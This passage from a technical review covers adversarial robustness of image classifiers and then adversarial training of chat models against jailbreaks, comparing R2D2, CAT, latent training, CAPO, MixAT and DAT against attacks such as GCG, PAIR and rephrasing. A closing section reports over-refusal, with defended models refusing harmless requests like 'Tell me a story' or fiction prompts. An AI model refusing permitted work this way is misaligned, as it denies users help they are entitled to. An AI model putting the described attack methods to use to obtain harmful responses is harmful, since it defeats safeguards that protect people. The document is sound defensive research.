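Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The third is a floor that better images can lower but a larger network or more data cannot. The fitted floor is 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect generator.

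According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at almost the same rate to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. With 100 times the computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times as large. By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for its data. The researchers tested this prediction with the compute-matched network in the table, which has 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It used the same training computation and scored 0.9 points higher. This is a good test because they had the prediction before they trained the network.

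The long-range forecast is much less certain. According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90% as computation grows without limit. Getting there would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which is close to a billion times the computation used for the record network and would take 25,000 current graphics processors some 3,000 years. A small error in the fitted exponents would change this estimate enormously. The forecast also applies only to TRADES with β = 5 on WideResNets, and a better method could level off at a different accuracy.

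### The images that fool people

The 90% plateau is close to human accuracy, which the same study estimated from the 2,629 images that the record network got wrong. The researchers judged 727 images invalid. Of these, 39% were deceptive, meaning that the attack had made, for example, a deer look like a horse to most participants as well as to the network. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

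Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for some of the network's errors, but most are on images that people can still read.

The figure for human accuracy is rough. The three people were members of the research team, and they looked only at images that had fooled the network. The estimate may be too high, because it assumes they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly and because the attack targeted the network rather than the people. Its match with the scaling-law plateau could therefore be partly luck.

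Still, these images matter to the argument about definitions. Some perturbations at 8/255 do change what an image shows, so the quantity $C$ of Pang and colleagues is evidently not zero. If a perturbed deer now looks like a horse, a network that still labels it a deer is wrong but gains robust accuracy. The usual definition may therefore count the wrong answer as correct for at least 7% of the test images.

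### Methods that claim to ease the trade-off

Some recent methods try to recover clean accuracy without more data. TRADES loses clean accuracy because it requires clean and perturbed images to get the same prediction, and the dummy-class defence adds extra classes to relax this requirement. But when Yu and colleagues tested the defence with an attack designed for those classes, its robust accuracy fell well below that of ordinary PGD training, so its better trade-off was largely an artefact of the earlier test.

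AutoAttack also revealed a smaller loss of robustness in friendly adversarial training, which PGD-10 had mostly missed. The softened labels of Lee and colleagues look more promising because they raised robust accuracy by one to two points while lowering clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. This gain is modest compared with those from extra data, and methods of this kind need testing in combination with generated images, which leave less overfitting to reduce.

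### "Exponential misalignment"

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric account of why even the best networks remain vulnerable. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample from it by starting with random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passes 90%.

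They measure the size of the set by the number of directions in which the samples vary. With $\lambda_j$ for the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the variance is equal in every direction, this equals the number of dimensions. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2.

The participation ratio is about 10 for CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class, but about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images that an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 confidently assigns to one class. So nearly every direction in image space contains images that the network confidently classifies as cats, and almost all of them look like noise to a person. The word "exponential" is used because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If the cat region fills almost the whole space,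 every dog image must be close to it, and a small perturbation is enough to move the image into that region.

Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension. The most robust networks had an average dimension of about 250, still some 25 times that of photographs. The dimension was lower for a few classes, such as deer (80) and dogs (133) in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, and that network's samples for those two classes were recognisable as animals. This fits an earlier observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the input gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

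The correlation is weak evidence because the sampling method may produce it. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is close to the maximum. When a network is easy to fool, a tiny change turns the noise into a confident "cat", and the samples are still essentially noise. The search has to change the image much more to convince a robust network, which lowers the dimension. The measure would then reflect how much the search changed the image, which is also a measure of robustness. One of Salvatore and colleagues' own controls suggests this. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a prompt of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

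The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, since they typically assign only 60–70% confidence to test images they classify correctly. Their samples therefore come from a more extreme region than an ordinary network's.

Salvatore and colleagues support the link between dimension and vulnerability with a toy model in which the class region is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. But a perturbation of 8/255 in every input value has a squared length of only about 3, so the toy model alone doesn't explain attacks that small. In the real networks, the distance fell towards zero as the dimension rose.

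They conclude that robustness will require networks whose perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as human concepts. None of the 18 networks had been trained with the goal of lowering that dimension. Training a network with a penalty on the dimension and testing it with AutoAttack would show whether a lower dimension causes robustness or is only correlated with it.

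## Adversarial training of language models, 2024–2026

PGD and TRADES were designed for images, whose pixel values can change by tiny amounts. From 2024, several groups adapted adversarial training to chatbots, which read text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time:

$$p_\theta(y\,|\,x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})$$

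Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful response anyway. Adversarial training for images aims to keep a classifier's label the same when the input changes slightly. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a chat model should never produce harmful content, whatever prompt it receives. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful response.

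### Searching over tokens

For text, the inner maximization is what *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls "a hard combinatorial problem". The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. An attack can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding, but a small step along it usually leads to a point that corresponds to no token. Trying every sequence is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Text attacks can therefore use gradients only to suggest which tokens to try, and must run the model on many candidates.

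*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, which trains on examples from GCG, an attack that searches for text to append to a request. GCG needed 20 minutes per example on one A100 graphics processor for a model with 7 billion weights. R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and improving eight of them a little before each weight update, much as "free" adversarial training reuses its perturbations. Training still took 16 hours on eight A100s.

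GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request.

### PGD on embeddings and activations

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, gave up on finding real tokens during training. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ directly to the embedding of each token in the prompt. With $E(x)$ for the embeddings, $h$ for a harmful response and $r$ for a refusal, the objective of this family of methods is

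$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon} \log p_\theta\big(h\,|\,E(x)+\delta\big) - \log p_\theta\big(r\,|\,E(x)+\delta\big)\Big] + \lambda\,U(\theta)$$

The attack makes the harmful response more likely and the refusal less likely, and training does the reverse. $U$ penalizes the loss of normal behaviour, and in CAT it is the cross-entropy on ordinary conversations.

CAT's attack maximizes only the first term, the probability of the harmful response. The attack and the weight update therefore optimize slightly different objectives, so CAT is not strictly a min-max method. The attack also targets only one harmful response. In image classification, training on targeted attacks had left networks vulnerable to changes in other directions. Similarly, a model trained with CAT could learn to avoid one harmful answer and still give another.

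The attack used by Xhonneux and colleagues takes ten gradient steps within a budget of 5–10% of the average embedding length. It requires 10 forward and 10 backward passes per example, compared with 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes in R2D2. One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with about 26 minutes for R2D2. Fine-tuning without the attack did not improve robustness, so the improvement depends on the perturbations.

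Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations rather than its input. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran PGD on the activations of four layers, only at the prompt token positions. They expected this to work better than perturbing the input because deeper layers represent more abstract features.

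One experiment on Llama-3-8B combined activation and embedding perturbations. GCG's success rate was 19.7% on the original model, 3.9% after refusal training without perturbations, and 0.9% after the same training with them. PAIR's success rates were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%, respectively. Refusal training alone provided much of the protection against GCG but made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. Only training with perturbations reduced both attacks' success rates. The results are averages over three training runs, which is unusual in this literature.

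### Two different KL terms

A model can reach a low adversarial loss by refusing everything, and the penalty $U$ is there to prevent this. For Llama-3, Sheshadri and colleagues used the KL divergence from the original model, whose weights $\theta_0$ stay frozen:

$$U(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{harmless}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)\Big]$$

Hu and colleagues use the same term. It resembles the one in TRADES but does the opposite job:

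| | KL term in TRADES | KL term in these defences |
|---|---|---|
| First prediction | Current network, clean image | Original network, harmless prompt |
| Second prediction | Current network, perturbed image | Current network, same prompt |
| Attack involved | Yes | No |
| Effect of a larger weight | More robustness | Behaviour closer to the original |

In TRADES, a large divergence means that an attack has changed the prediction, whereas here it means that training has changed the model's answer to a harmless question. The divergence term here therefore serves the same purpose as the clean cross-entropy in TRADES.

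The TRADES term would be a poor substitute for refusal training. If a model complies with a harmful request both with and without the perturbation, its two predictions agree, so the penalty is near zero. This is common for Zephyr-7B, a chat model that complied with 85% of plain harmful requests in one test.

Xhonneux and colleagues also proposed CAPO, which needs no harmless data. It measures how much training has increased the model's preference for the refusal over the harmful response:

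$$m = \log\frac{p_\theta(r\,|\,x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(r\,|\,x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(h\,|\,x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(h\,|\,x)}$$

CAPO minimizes $(m - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target is $m = 2$, which multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 7.4, and the loss penalizes any further increase. This keeps the model close to the original without an explicit KL term. A smaller $\beta$ means more robustness and less utility, the reverse of its effect in TRADES. On the small model Phi-3-mini, CAPO reduced the success rates of the text attacks GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN to zero.

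### Does robustness carry over to text attacks?

A text attack replaces or adds whole tokens, which generally moves the prompt outside the small region around the original embeddings that training covers. Even a perfect inner maximization during training would therefore not guarantee robustness to text attacks.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why training against embedding changes helps, using a simplified model whose embedding is a linear map $W$. A change of length $a$ in the input moves the embedding by at most $\sigma a$, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of $W$, so training against all embedding changes up to $\varepsilon$ covers all input changes up to $\varepsilon/\sigma$. But the inputs in this model are continuous vectors, so the argument does not address the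 main difficulty with text, which is that text is discrete.

In encouraging early experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to just four models, all Gemma variants, so this is weak evidence that the correlation holds for other models and attacks.

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, made a much larger comparison, with 33 models, 300 harmful requests and six text attacks. Embedding attacks predicted the combined success of the text attacks fairly well, with a linear correlation of up to 0.87, and took 5 seconds per request instead of 1,731. However, plain harmful requests with no attack ranked the models even better, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so embedding attacks may mostly measure a model's general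 safety. Most of the 33 models had not been trained against embedding attacks, and the correlation could well be weaker among those that had.

### What later tests found

*MixAT* (2025) retested the earlier defences on 40 harmful requests, using six attacks as well as the plain requests. It also introduced a method of the same name, which first rephrases a harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased version. All figures below are percentages for Zephyr-7B. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one method succeeded, and XSTest measures how often the model answers harmless questions that sound harmful:

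| Defence | Training attack | Rephrasing | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | Token search | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | Embeddings | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Latent, KL term | Activations | 62.5 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Latent, cross-entropy term | Activations | 30.0 | 27.5 | 20.0 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
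| Rephrasing only | Rephrased text | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | Rephrased text and embeddings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | The same, plus token search | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on embedding attacks also protects against text attacks. CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 85% to 5%, but for 70% of requests, at least one attack still got a harmful response. Training only on rephrasings nearly stopped rephrasing attacks but left GCG's success rate at 55%. MixAT combined embedding attacks with rephrasings and did far better. As with images, the training attack has to target the current model. When MixAT's attack targeted the original model throughout training, the any-attack success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

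These numbers are imprecise because they come from only 40 requests, and 6 successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 29%. The results also depend on the attack settings and the choice of requests. Xhonneux and colleagues measured PAIR success rates of 40% for R2D2 and 10% for CAT, whereas *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 42.5%, which reverses the order. *MixAT* also reports that the released code did not reproduce the robustness of the published latent-training model for Llama-3, so the latent rows in the table may understate the method's robustness.

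Hu and colleagues then argued that all these methods train on too few kinds of request. A model may resist an optimized attack but comply with a simple rewording or translation that its training data did not cover. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to write varied prompts that would fit a known harmful response. It then applies CAT to 1,600 of these prompts. This resembles the use of generated images for CIFAR-10.

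They tested on 100 harmful requests. "Inpainting" is an attack that also takes its prompts from a diffusion language model, and "variations" tries many random changes to the prompt. The any-attack column includes plain requests (percentages, Llama-3-8B):

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Variations | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
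| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| DAT without embedding attack | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

In MixAT's own tests, the version with GCG failed on 15% of requests for this model. A single new attack raised the failure rate to 77%, while the familiar attacks succeeded on less than 5% of requests. Without the embedding attack, the random variations succeeded on 88% of requests (fifth row), so varied prompts cannot replace the inner maximization.

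DAT's lead over CAT on Llama-3 comes almost entirely from the Inpainting attack, which uses the same kind of generator that produced DAT's training prompts. The comparison therefore favours DAT, much as a GCG test favours R2D2. On the other attacks, including plain requests, the success rates add up to 17 points for CAT and 18 for DAT. The evidence for DAT is stronger on Qwen2.5-14B, where it was also more robust than CAT to three of the other four attacks and the any-attack rate fell from 93% to 18%.

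Athalye and colleagues exposed masked gradients in image classifiers by designing a separate attack for each defence. Neither retest did this, so the reported success rates are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve. Repeated sampling also raises success rates. When *MixAT* drew ten responses to each prompt, increasing the randomness made at least one harmful response more likely but hardly changed the average success rate.

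### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means that a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. On XSTest, CAT roughly halved the share of harmless questions that Zephyr answered. The model trained with R2D2 answered only 30% of simple requests such as "Tell me a story". It had partly learned to refuse requests because of how they were phrased. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it would tell the story if the user asked politely, and that politeness also made it answer harmful requests.

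The same effect appears with newer training attacks. *CHASE* (2026) trains a model against an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to reword requests. The defended model too often refuses harmless requests involving fiction, role-play and games, the framings the attacker tends to use.

The KL term does not prevent over-refusal. Hu and colleagues used it for both CAT and DAT, and XSTest compliance still fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, probably because the term preserves behaviour only on prompts like the ordinary conversations in the harmless training set, whereas XSTest questions resemble harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 99.8% compliance for Llama-3 on harmless requests written by GPT-4, but *MixAT* reports 63.6% on XSTest for the model they released. Results from different papers are hard to compare even on XSTest, because the undefended Llama-3 scored 66.0% in Hu and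 colleagues' paper and 98.0% in *MixAT*.

Robustness may not require over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. But those models differ in data and training, which could hide a trade-off within any one method. *MixAT* shows such a trade-off. Its training stores the weight changes separately from the original weights, so they can be scaled up or down afterwards. Larger changes made the model more robust, but beyond the trained strength it also refused far more.

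### Lost capability and computation

Multiple-choice tests make the loss of capability look small. MixAT lowered Llama-3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.8% to 59.1%, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates open-ended answers, fell from 73.3 to 55.6. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, MMLU can mislead because researchers usually run it without the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat, and a model may refuse much more often when that formatting is present.

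Adversarial training in embedding or latent space takes much less compute than R2D2, though the savings are smaller than the largest claims suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues needed over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Xhonneux and colleagues claim a 299-fold saving in passes, but they assume 2,000 weight updates for R2D2, whereas *HarmBench* reports 500. *MixAT* estimates the cost of training Zephyr at $192 for R2D2, $20 for CAT and $11 for MixAT. Adding examples from GCG, which searches over tokens, to a tenth of MixAT's training raised its cost to $80.

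Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with a single attack step, setting the step size equal to the budget. This version was about as robust as the ten-step version but had slightly worse utility. They did not report the sudden collapse that one-step training often causes in image classifiers, but CAPO's standard training lasts only 360 updates, which may be too few for a collapse to develop.
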